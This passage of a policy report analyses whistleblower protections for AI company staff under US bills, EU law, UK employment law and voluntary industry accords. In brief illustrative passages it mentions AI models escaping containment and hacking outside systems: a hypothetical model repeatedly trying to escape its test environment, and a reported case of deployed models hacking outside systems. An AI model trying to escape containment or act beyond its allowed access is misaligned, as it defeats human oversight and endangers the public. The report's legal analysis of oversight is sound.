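- **Penalties.** The Department of Labor could fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and managers who knowingly retaliated could go to prison.
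- **Going public.** Workers could speak publicly if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Classified information would stay excluded.

The visa proposal deals with a threat that double back pay cannot fix, because a worker who has to leave the country can hardly return to her old job. The need for temporary orders is less clear, since the aviation procedure already lets the Department of Labor order reinstatement after a preliminary finding in the worker's favor. Companies would probably oppose the fines and public disclosure most strongly. A fine of 1 percent of revenue would be $50 million per violation for a developer with $5 billion in revenue, while California's labor commissioner can impose at most $10,000 for retaliation.

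### Amendment 6115 to the defense bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections in amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy bill that Congress passes every year. A proposal that becomes part of the defense bill doesn't need a vote of its own, and Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

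They also wrote that the amendment strengthens the proposal by protecting contractors as well as employees. But the 2025 U.S. Senate bill already names independent contractors, including former ones, so the amendment seems to keep that coverage rather than add to it. The important change is to the proposal's route through Congress.

Senators file many amendments that never get a vote. The Congressional Record lists two others that Grassley submitted to the same defense bill, S. 4784, as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that the Senate had received them but had not taken them up. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the version passed by the full House with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee, so the full Senate had apparently not yet passed its own. Without a Senate vote,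 the amendment's sponsors would have had to persuade the lawmakers negotiating the final text to include it.

Whether they succeeded is unconfirmed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, appears to be the compromise text, since it refers to a joint explanatory statement. Its titles on weapons purchases and research contain no section on AI whistleblowers, but the bill has nine divisions, including one for "other matters", and an employment protection could easily be in a later part.

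### The Great American AI Act and its bargain

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a 269-page discussion draft. Section 113 has the same title as the main section of the Grassley bill, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers", and Obernolte sponsors the House version of that bill, so the draft probably builds on it. Sayidali and colleagues credit the Grassley bill, the defense amendment and, "to an extent", the draft with protecting workers who act on a reasonable belief, covering internal and external reports, and barring forced arbitration agreements made before a dispute arises.

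How much section 113 would help staff depends mainly on which dangers they could report. The draft defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and dollar thresholds as SB 53, but doesn't require the harm to happen in a single incident. It still leaves out cyberattacks that a human directs. Tying the whistleblower section to that definition would protect few warnings about dangers that break no law, far fewer than keeping the Grassley bill's standard would. The sponsors invited comments so that they could revise the draft before introducing it.

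Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require large frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, with liability of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that leading developers would face audits twice a year. In return, for three years federal law would preempt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy the models.

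According to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call, the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, including their whistleblower standards, and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. Roll Call notes that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Preemption gives developers one set of rules on model development instead of several. In return, supporters of stricter regulation would get binding federal duties and protections for staff, which might persuade some of them to accept preemption. Republicans had already tried in 2025 to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The groups campaigning for the Grassley bill do not seem to want this trade. In December 2025 a coalition of whistleblower organizations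 sent Congress a letter supporting the bill and opposing preemption.

Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. None of these reported objections concerns the whistleblower protections.

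In July, House members from both parties introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). This shows that lawmakers can split the package. They could also pass the whistleblower section without preemption, though supporters of preemption would then lose a bargaining chip.

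Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough". It is unclear whether the bill protects whistleblowers. If it overrode SB 53 without replacing that law's staff protections, Anthropic would be weakening terms it praised when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025.

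### What workers in California and New York would gain or lose

The Grassley bill has no preemption clause, so on its own it would add to state law. An engineer in San Francisco who found that a model helps human hackers attack hospitals could report the danger even if she had found no violation of law, as long as she reasonably believed the company was not responding properly. The bill would also protect contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. Employees and contractors could both report to a member of Congress and claim double back pay. Gantt considers the bill better than SB 53 because it protects more people and more kinds of disclosure while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests.

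A New York engineer would gain less, because section 740 of the state's labor law already covers contractors and dangers that break no law. The bill would still let her go to a federal agency without first telling her supervisor. It would also give her an easier test of causation to meet, at least before the Department of Labor.

The Great American AI Act could leave AI company staff in California worse off in some ways. Staff at large developers would lose SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, and the regular updates that come with it, if Congress displaced these rules without writing them into federal law. The Grassley bill wouldn't replace the channel, since it doesn't require one. California also couldn't extend SB 53's protections to contractors while the Great American AI Act was in force, if courts treated that as regulating AI development.

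California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, would probably survive, because it applies to every industry and doesn't specifically regulate AI development. It also protects reports of federal violations. If federal duties replaced SB 53's, it could still protect a California employee who reported that her company had broken its published safety framework, as long as federal law prohibited that.

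New York workers have less to lose, because Section 740 is also a general law and the RAISE Act, New York's frontier safety law, has no separate employee protections that Congress could displace. The main drawback would be that New York could find it harder to add such protections for three years.

| Worker | The Grassley bill alone | A package that displaces state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher in California | Gains a lower threshold for reporting dangers, and double back pay | Could lose SB 53's anonymous channel and regular updates |
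| Product engineer or contractor in California | Gains protection for warnings about dangers that break no law | Gains the same only if the package uses a similar standard |
| Engineer or contractor in New York | Gains a direct route to federal officials and stronger remedies | Probably keeps section 740, but may wait longer for new state protections |

The exchange could be good for AI staff by Steinhauser's test if Congress kept the Grassley bill's danger standard and copied SB 53's reporting channel. Without those terms, California's safety researchers could have weaker protections than they do today.

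### Why the Grassley bill has not moved

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, in June 2025 to support the bill, according to the Office of Senator Grassley. A year later, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both the Senate and House versions as "Introduced".

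There seems to be no public explanation for the delay, which is surprising in some ways because whistleblower protection is popular in the Senate. Gantt notes that more than thirty senators from both parties belong to a caucus devoted to it. There is also no obvious record of industry opposition to this bill. No AI developer signed the supporters' letter, but that doesn't mean any of them lobbied against it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said in *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast episode about the bill, that it was no "huge giveaway to industry" and that at worst it "doesn't go far enough."

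Committee procedure may explain part of the delay. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but his bill is in Cassidy's committee, so he could not schedule a vote on it. His attempt to attach it to the defense bill fits this explanation, though senators often do this simply because the defense bill is likely to pass. In the House, Obernolte put whistleblower protections into his larger draft, which may have given him less reason to push the short bill separately. The protections would then have to wait for an agreement on preemption, which is much harder to reach.

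If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. After the November elections, Democrats are set to control both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight. Cassidy and Grassley would lose their chairmanships. Coons, who would then be in the majority, could reintroduce the bill, and the new leaders would have to decide whether to pass it separately or hold it for another deal on state law.

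## European Union and United Kingdom law

Staff in the European Union already have much of the protection that Congress is considering. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive forbids employers from punishing people who report breaches of many EU laws. Since August 2, 2026, it has expressly covered the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom left the EU before it had to implement the Directive. In one respect, the UK's older law suits AI warnings better, because it protects workers who report a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

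### Article 87 and the change on August 2, 2026

Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 87*, is a single sentence. It provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards for protecting whistleblowers. Each member state must meet them through its own law, so a fired employee normally sues under national law. The Directive defines a breach as an act that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of EU rules. People can report a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen, or an attempt to hide one. They need only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it.

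Before August 2026, AI staff had to connect their reports to a field that the Directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection. In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), AIWI argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive covered it from the start. However, the European Commission said that protection would not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act until August 2, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission's reading fits the text better, because the Directive protects reports about the laws listed in its annex. Several later EU laws amended the Directive, but the AI Act did not.

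On August 2, the Commission also gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, gain access to their models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These developers had already been subject to the AI Act's rules for a year. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, can now act on what a whistleblower tells it.

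The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Koivula and Koch's guide for AI staff on the Directive gives the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

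### Who can report, and to whom

The Directive covers employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and organizations connected to the whistleblower. SB 53 covers only employees with certain safety responsibilities.

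The Directive could help outside evaluators because its list of forms of retaliation includes canceling a contract for goods or services. If a tester at an evaluation firm in Berlin reports that a developer has broken the AI Act, and the developer then ends its contract with her firm, the tester and the firm could both have a claim. American law rarely covers this situation. The Directive is less clear about a developer that withdraws access it had granted without a contract.

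A company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential. The company must acknowledge each report within seven days, assign it to an impartial person or department, and tell the reporter within three months what it has done or plans to do. National authorities have the same deadlines but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases.

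The employee can go directly to an authority without using the internal channel first, although member states must encourage internal reports where the company can deal with the problem and she sees no risk of retaliation. In New York, by contrast, she would usually have to tell a supervisor first.

The Directive also protects people who go public, which the "right to warn" signatories had asked for as a last resort. There are two main routes:

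- She reported to an authority, with or without an earlier internal report, and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. She can also go public if she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or achieve little, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the company.

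The first route could be risky for AI staff. An ignored internal report is never enough by itself to protect an employee who goes public. The Directive also requires that the response was not in fact "appropriate", and this condition does not mention her reasonable belief. If an authority investigates and closes the case, and a court later finds that response adequate, she could lose her protection even if she sincerely disagreed. The second route does depend on reasonable belief, so it may be safer for someone who knows of an urgent danger.

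### Proof, secrets and contracts

An employee who brings a case under the Directive has to prove only that she made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". This is easier for her than the American contributing-factor test, which also requires some evidence connecting the report to the punishment. The employer's burden may also be easier to meet, though, since the Directive doesn't require the "clear and convincing" evidence that many American statutes do.

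An employee can lawfully disclose a trade secret if her report meets the Directive's conditions and she has reasonable grounds to believe that she needs to disclose the secret to reveal a breach. This protection can extend to public disclosures, unlike the American immunity for trade secrets. But if she reports that a developer skipped a required test and attaches the model's weights, she has probably disclosed more than she needed to. The Directive also doesn't override rules on classified information or excuse a separate crime, such as hacking into a colleague's account to get the evidence.

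An authority that receives a trade secret in a whistleblower's report may use it only as far as necessary to follow up the report. This should reassure companies, because their secrets stay with officials who have a duty to protect them.

No contract, company policy or arbitration agreement can waive or limit rights under the Directive, so the release and arbitration clause in OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have defeated a retaliation claim. But the Directive protects reports of breaches, not criticism in general. A former employee who told a newspaper that her company was reckless, without revealing a breach, could still face a claim under a non-disparagement clause.

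Courts must be able to order temporary relief while a case continues, and a successful whistleblower is entitled to full compensation under national law. That should include lost equity, though national courts may calculate it differently. Member states must penalize companies that retaliate or obstruct a report, and people who knowingly report false information.

### Differences between member states

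According to Koivula and Koch, all member states had adopted whistleblower laws by July 2025, more than three years after the deadline. Not all of these laws meet the Directive's standards. A 2024 Commission report found that several countries needed to improve the range of breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. Countries also differ on when people may go public, and some provide additional damages.

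EU law lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but it still protects anyone who reports anonymously and is later identified. Practical help also varies by country. Belgium's human rights institute offers whistleblowers psychological, legal and financial support. Ireland had not named an authority to receive reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide.

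Some national laws may need amending before they clearly cover the AI Act, and Koivula and Koch warned that countries might be late in amending them. An employee in a country that is late could argue that Article 87 of the Act applies directly, because the Act is a regulation and takes effect without a national law. The argument seems good, but she would have to make it in court after losing her job.

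Some countries go further than the Directive requires. French law also protects people who report a threat to the general interest, and Irish law protects workers who report a likely danger to someone's health or safety. Neither law requires the report to involve a breach of the AI Act. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so their staff there may have better protection than the Directive alone gives for a safety warning that doesn't allege a breach.

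### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025 the AI Office opened its own channel for whistleblowers, which AIWI calls the first in the world dedicated to AI staff. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or to a company whose AI systems the AI Office supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the tool also covers reports about organizations that use such systems.

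A whistleblower can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets her follow the case and answer questions without giving her name. According to AIWI, three staff members receive the reports, and they need her consent to share information that would identify her. Eucrim reports that she should hear within seven working days that the report has arrived, and within 14 whether the AI Office can handle it. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Members of the public have a separate form, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires their names and contact details.

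The AI Office's inbox cannot reliably protect a whistleblower's identity when only a few people know the reported facts. If five people at a company have seen a test result and the AI Office asks about it, the company can probably guess who reported it. The whistleblower may then need the Directive's ban on retaliation as well as the AI Office's promise of confidentiality.

The EU Whistleblower Directive expressly protects people who report to an EU body on the same conditions as those who report to a national authority. Reporting a breach of the rules on general-purpose models directly to the AI Office therefore looks as safe as reporting it to a national authority, at least where national law follows the Directive correctly, and it may be faster. Koivula and Koch, however, thought a whistleblower would probably get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority, which could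 pass the case to the EU.

The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool, or what came of their reports. AIWI, which gave the AI Office limited advice on the tool's policies, praised its confidentiality rules but said it could not verify how they worked in practice. The office's capacity is another concern. According to an Agence Europe headline, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety.

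### How the Code of Practice was negotiated

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so the EU arranged for a code of practice that explains how developers can meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office chose the experts, who could not have financial interests in the outcome.

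Work on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began on September 30, 2024, with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a separate workshop on October 23, three weeks before the first draft, for companies that develop the models. The experts held further workshops with these companies between drafts, while civil society groups and others commented through surveys and working groups. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues report in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the survey on the first draft received 354 responses and the survey on the second received 336. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the final version to July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act.

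The promises on whistleblowing became weaker in form with each draft from the second onward. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, had a full commitment under which companies with more than 50 employees would set up the channels the Directive requires and protect the people who used them. The draft also suggested ways to measure compliance, including anonymous reporting of systemic risks, yearly training and records of how quickly the company responded.

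Some participants objected that summarizing the Directive could create confusion if the summary differed from it. Others worried that the Directive does not require companies with fewer than 50 workers to set up reporting channels. Oliver and colleagues therefore moved the Directive to an explanatory passage and replaced it with what they called a "modest" commitment that companies of any size would not retaliate against a worker who told the AI Office or a national authority about systemic risks.

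This shorter promise was better for staff in one important way. The Directive protects reports of breaches, whereas the third draft would have protected information about risks even if the company had broken no rule.

The final *Safety and Security Chapter* of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) no longer has a separate commitment on retaliation. Companies instead promise to "promote a healthy risk culture", and the chapter lists seven examples of what might indicate one. The last is not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks.

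| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the promise | Commitment | Commitment | One example of a healthy risk culture |
| Protected people | Those covered by the Directive, at companies with more than 50 employees | Any worker | Anyone who learned the information through work for the company |
| Protected information | Breaches of EU law | Systemic risks | Systemic risks, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information |
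| Internal channels | Required, with deadlines | Mentioned only as a duty under the Directive | Active use of them is another example |
| Notice to staff | Any AI Office mailbox for whistleblowers | The same mailbox, once a year | The company's own policy, once a year, as another example |

The final example is fairly generous. It covers anyone who worked for the company, and it names legal action and negative evaluations as retaliation. But a company that had punished someone for going to the AI Office could still argue that it had a healthy risk culture for other reasons, such as good results in anonymous staff surveys. The third draft would not have allowed that argument, though the AI Office might well reject it anyway.

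It is unclear who wanted the last change, because the drafts explained their revisions without naming the companies or groups behind them, and the final chapter has no such explanations. One possible reason for the change is that a company objected that the commitment went beyond the AI Act, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not mention retaliation against people who report those risks.

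In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the code's language on whistleblowing. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list.

Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act, but it doesn't give employees a contract they can enforce. Staff at Meta's EU offices therefore lose little without Meta's signature, because the Directive applies to Meta either way.

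### Dangers that breach no duty

Many dangers that would be legal in the United States probably breach the EU's AI Act. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical model that can carry out crippling cyberattacks. If the company sold it in the EU, an employee there could report a breach of Article 55, which requires the company to reduce systemic risks. She would not have to show that the company had committed fraud or broken an obscure criminal law.

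The main gap is that the AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Yet under the code, companies should manage systemic risks throughout development, including before release. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive would protect someone who reports a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model.

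Suppose a researcher in Munich finds that an experimental model repeatedly tries to escape its test environment. She can argue that a breach is very likely if the company is about to sell the model in the EU, but there may be no breach to report if it plans to use the model only to help its own engineers. Her reasonable belief protects her if she misjudges the company's plans, but not if she knows them and understands that the AI Act does not apply. This gap is serious because developers may run their most capable models internally for months before release.

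The third draft's commitment would have helped her if the company had signed the code and the code covered the model. A colleague doing the same work in Dublin or Paris might be able to rely on the broader national law.

### An American employee who reports to Brussels

People working outside the EU can use the AI Office's tool. An engineer in San Francisco whose employer sells its models in the EU may know of a breach that nobody in the company's European offices has seen. But AIWI says the Directive will not protect her from retaliation, because EU law does not govern her contract.

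California law may not protect her either. Section 1102.5 doesn't cover breaches of foreign law, and SB 53 doesn't include the AI Office among the recipients it names. If she sends the office trade secrets, the American immunity won't protect her, since it covers only disclosures to American officials and lawyers. AIWI notes that she might qualify for protection through the SEC if the company also misled its shareholders, but she would have to follow a separate procedure.

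Her company may have signed the code, and the example about retaliation is not limited to staff in Europe. If the company fired her, the AI Office could treat the firing as evidence that the company was not keeping its promises. That might worry the company, but it wouldn't give her back her job.

Anonymity is therefore her main protection. If the problem also breaches American law, she would be safer if she reported that breach to her manager or an American authority as well. The company would then find it harder to show that it had fired her only for writing to Brussels.

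### The Employment Rights Act 1996

British workers have had a general whistleblower law since 1999, when Parliament's amendments to the Employment Rights Act 1996 took effect. Section 43B protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, and a past, present or likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual".

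A worker who reports that a model helps people make pathogens doesn't need to identify a law that her company has broken. She also doesn't have to predict 50 deaths, as she might under SB 53, and the people in danger can be members of the public.

A worker needs more than a general fear, because the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018) that a disclosure must have enough factual content to tend to show the wrongdoing or danger. The word "likely" in section 43B could also be an obstacle. In *Kraus v Penta*, a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, an employment appeal tribunal read it as "more probable than not". A catastrophe with a 5 percent chance of happening would fail that test. But the section refers to people being *endangered*, so a worker could argue that the release would probably expose them to a serious risk, even if the risk itself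 was small.

Section 43J voids any agreement between a worker and her employer, including a settlement agreement, to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. The rest of the agreement can remain in force, so an employer can still protect its trade secrets and may be able to restrict other criticism.

British law is weaker than the Directive on proof. A worker's claim for unfair dismissal succeeds only if the disclosure was the sole or main reason for the dismissal. If a company fired her mostly for breaking a confidentiality rule and partly for a safety warning, she could lose. For punishments short of dismissal, the disclosure need only have had a material influence. A worker who wins an unfair dismissal claim can receive compensation without the usual cap, which matters when much of her pay is in shares. A dismissed worker can also ask a tribunal, within seven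 days of her dismissal, for an order that keeps her contract going until the hearing.

### Google DeepMind's staff in London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the 1996 Act covers many of the people who build and test Google's most advanced models. A researcher there who warns her manager that a model endangers the public makes a protected disclosure if she meets the conditions of section 43B. Google cannot take away her statutory rights through its whistleblowing policy.

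A Google employee covered by British whistleblower law can also report a breach of the EU's AI Act, because British law, unlike California's, protects reports about breaches of foreign law. It would protect her, for example, if she told her manager that Google, which sells its models in the EU, had failed to reduce a systemic risk as Article 55 of the Act requires.

Choosing an outside recipient is harder for her. The government keeps a list of "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, who can receive reports about particular subjects. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with some dangers to the public from people's work but does not specialize in frontier AI. She could also tell a member of Parliament about a subject the list covers. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, does not appear to be on the list.

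She would usually need to meet stricter conditions to report to the AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office or a newspaper. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, act reasonably, and not act for personal gain. She must also have told her employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or, in some cases, the destruction of evidence. If the danger is exceptionally serious, she can report externally without meeting this last condition, as long as doing so is reasonable.

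Google could remove much of this difficulty by naming the AI Security Institute in its reporting procedure. When a worker follows such a procedure and reports to someone other than her employer, the Act treats the disclosure as one made to the employer. However, a worker loses protection if she commits a crime by disclosing the information, so staff who handle official secrets in government projects have to be especially careful.

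Section 43J covers agreements between a worker and her employer, but Google staff receive their shares from its parent company, Alphabet. If Alphabet put a gagging term in a share agreement, it might argue that the section does not apply. A worker could answer that taking away her shares because of a protected disclosure is still retaliation.

### Reform in 2025 and 2026

Parliament passed the Employment Rights Act 2025 in December 2025. Since April 2026, reports of sexual harassment have expressly counted as disclosures that can qualify for whistleblower protection. The Act also provides for extending the deadline for tribunal claims from three months to six, and for banning many agreements that silence workers about harassment or discrimination. The longer deadline would help an AI researcher who needed more time to find a lawyer, but the other changes have little to do with AI safety.

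The 2025 Act omits two reforms that campaigners wanted. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, has argued for an independent Office of the Whistleblower, and the charity Protect has argued for a legal duty on employers to investigate workers' concerns. An independent office could give AI staff somewhere to report concerns without their first having to work out which regulator is responsible. A duty to investigate would help staff whose managers ignore their warnings, since the current law protects them from punishment but does not require the company to investigate.

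Ministers could make a smaller change without an act of Parliament by adding the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons, which they can amend by order. DeepMind staff could then take a safety warning directly to the officials best able to understand it.

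## The White House accord and government purchasing contracts

Governments can also get commitments from AI suppliers without passing a new law, either by negotiating a public accord, as the White House did with six companies in September 2026, or by attaching conditions when they buy AI. The accord depends on staff to notice and report problems but does not protect the staff who do. Federal contractor law already protects some of these staff, including some who warn of dangers that don't involve a violation of the law.

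### Four commitments and no penalties

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which goes through the document almost clause by clause, each company agreed to set up four layers of "controls and audits":

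1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that models do not hack into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
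4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee this work. The staff who run the controls report to them, as do auditors inside and outside the company, and the directors ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that the models are so complex that outsiders find them very hard to get into. This complexity is also a good reason to protect insiders, who already understand the models.

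The accord set no dates. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
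| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House said the companies "will aim" to meet the measures, and that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a date.

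The task force is also building a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders told the companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The system appears to be for companies rather than individual employees, but it could still affect employees who raise concerns. An engineer's written warning can show when her company first knew about a problem, so a company that fears blame for reporting late has reason both to act on the warning quickly and to discourage her from writing it down.

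### How the accord depends on staff

The accord's four commitments do not mention whistleblowers, retaliation or confidentiality agreements. The closest provision requires that the board committee receive reports from the teams running the controls. This gives those teams a route to the board, but the accord does not stop the company from punishing someone who uses it, and it does not give engineers on other teams a similar route.

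Suppose a company has a control that cuts a model off from the internet during tests, and an engineer knows that her colleagues often disable it to save time. The internal team may not find out unless she tells them. An external auditor who reads the procedures may see nothing wrong, and might learn the truth only by talking to her without her manager present. The board committee learns what the team and the auditor know. If the engineer is afraid to speak, all three may conclude that the control works.

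Her fear could be reasonable even in California. The state's whistleblower laws do not list private auditors among the people who can receive a protected report. The accord is also not a law, so an employee who reports only that her company is ignoring it has not reported a legal violation. She would have a better claim if the company had told customers or investors that it was complying, because such a false statement may break consumer or securities law. If she is a covered employee under SB 53, she could also report a catastrophic danger to the company's internal team, provided someone on it has the authority to investigate.

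Freedom to speak would not be enough by itself. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Those staff had spoken up, but they lacked someone with the power and the will to act. A board committee that heard from them directly might have helped. But OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that same week, and whatever the reason, this probably made their colleagues more cautious about talking to outsiders.

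Bommasani and colleagues had recommended whistleblower protections together with safe harbors for outside evaluators, because whistleblowers and evaluators can both reveal more than developers choose to disclose. The accord involves outside evaluators but includes neither protection.

An earlier agreement, a voluntary framework that the leading AI companies accepted in August 2026, lets the government review their frontier models. The administration does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether government reviewers may interview staff in private, and most employees presumably cannot tell whether their company is keeping to the terms.

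### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies, but Google, Meta and the US government did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

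None of these reported promises protects staff, although the alerts, like the White House accord's audits, depend on staff. A company can share an alert only after someone inside has recognized an incident and said so. The Paris Call is weaker than the accord on testing, because each company can presumably decide that an outside test is not appropriate. It could influence alerts more, since several governments would expect to receive them and might ask why one was late.

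The EU's Code of Practice, which is also voluntary, at least gives protection from retaliation as an example of a healthy risk culture.

### Federal law for contractors' employees

Two federal statutes protect the staff of government contractors. The general one, 41 U.S.C. 4712, began as a pilot program in 2013, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. The other, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. Under both, a company may not punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably takes to be evidence of:

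- gross waste of federal money, or gross mismanagement or abuse of authority in connection with a federal contract or grant;
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a contract, including the competition for it;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Dangers are the most important of these for AI staff. The danger may not have to involve the contract. The general statute puts the words "related to a Federal contract" after violations of law, which suggests that they do not apply to dangers. The defense statute is clearer because it lists dangers as a separate item that does not mention a contract. A company could still argue that Congress meant to protect federal programs, not to regulate everything contractors do.

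The employee can report to a member or committee of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Government Accountability Office, the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, or a court. She can also report inside the company, but only to someone responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct, which may not include her own supervisor. Journalists and private evaluators do not qualify.

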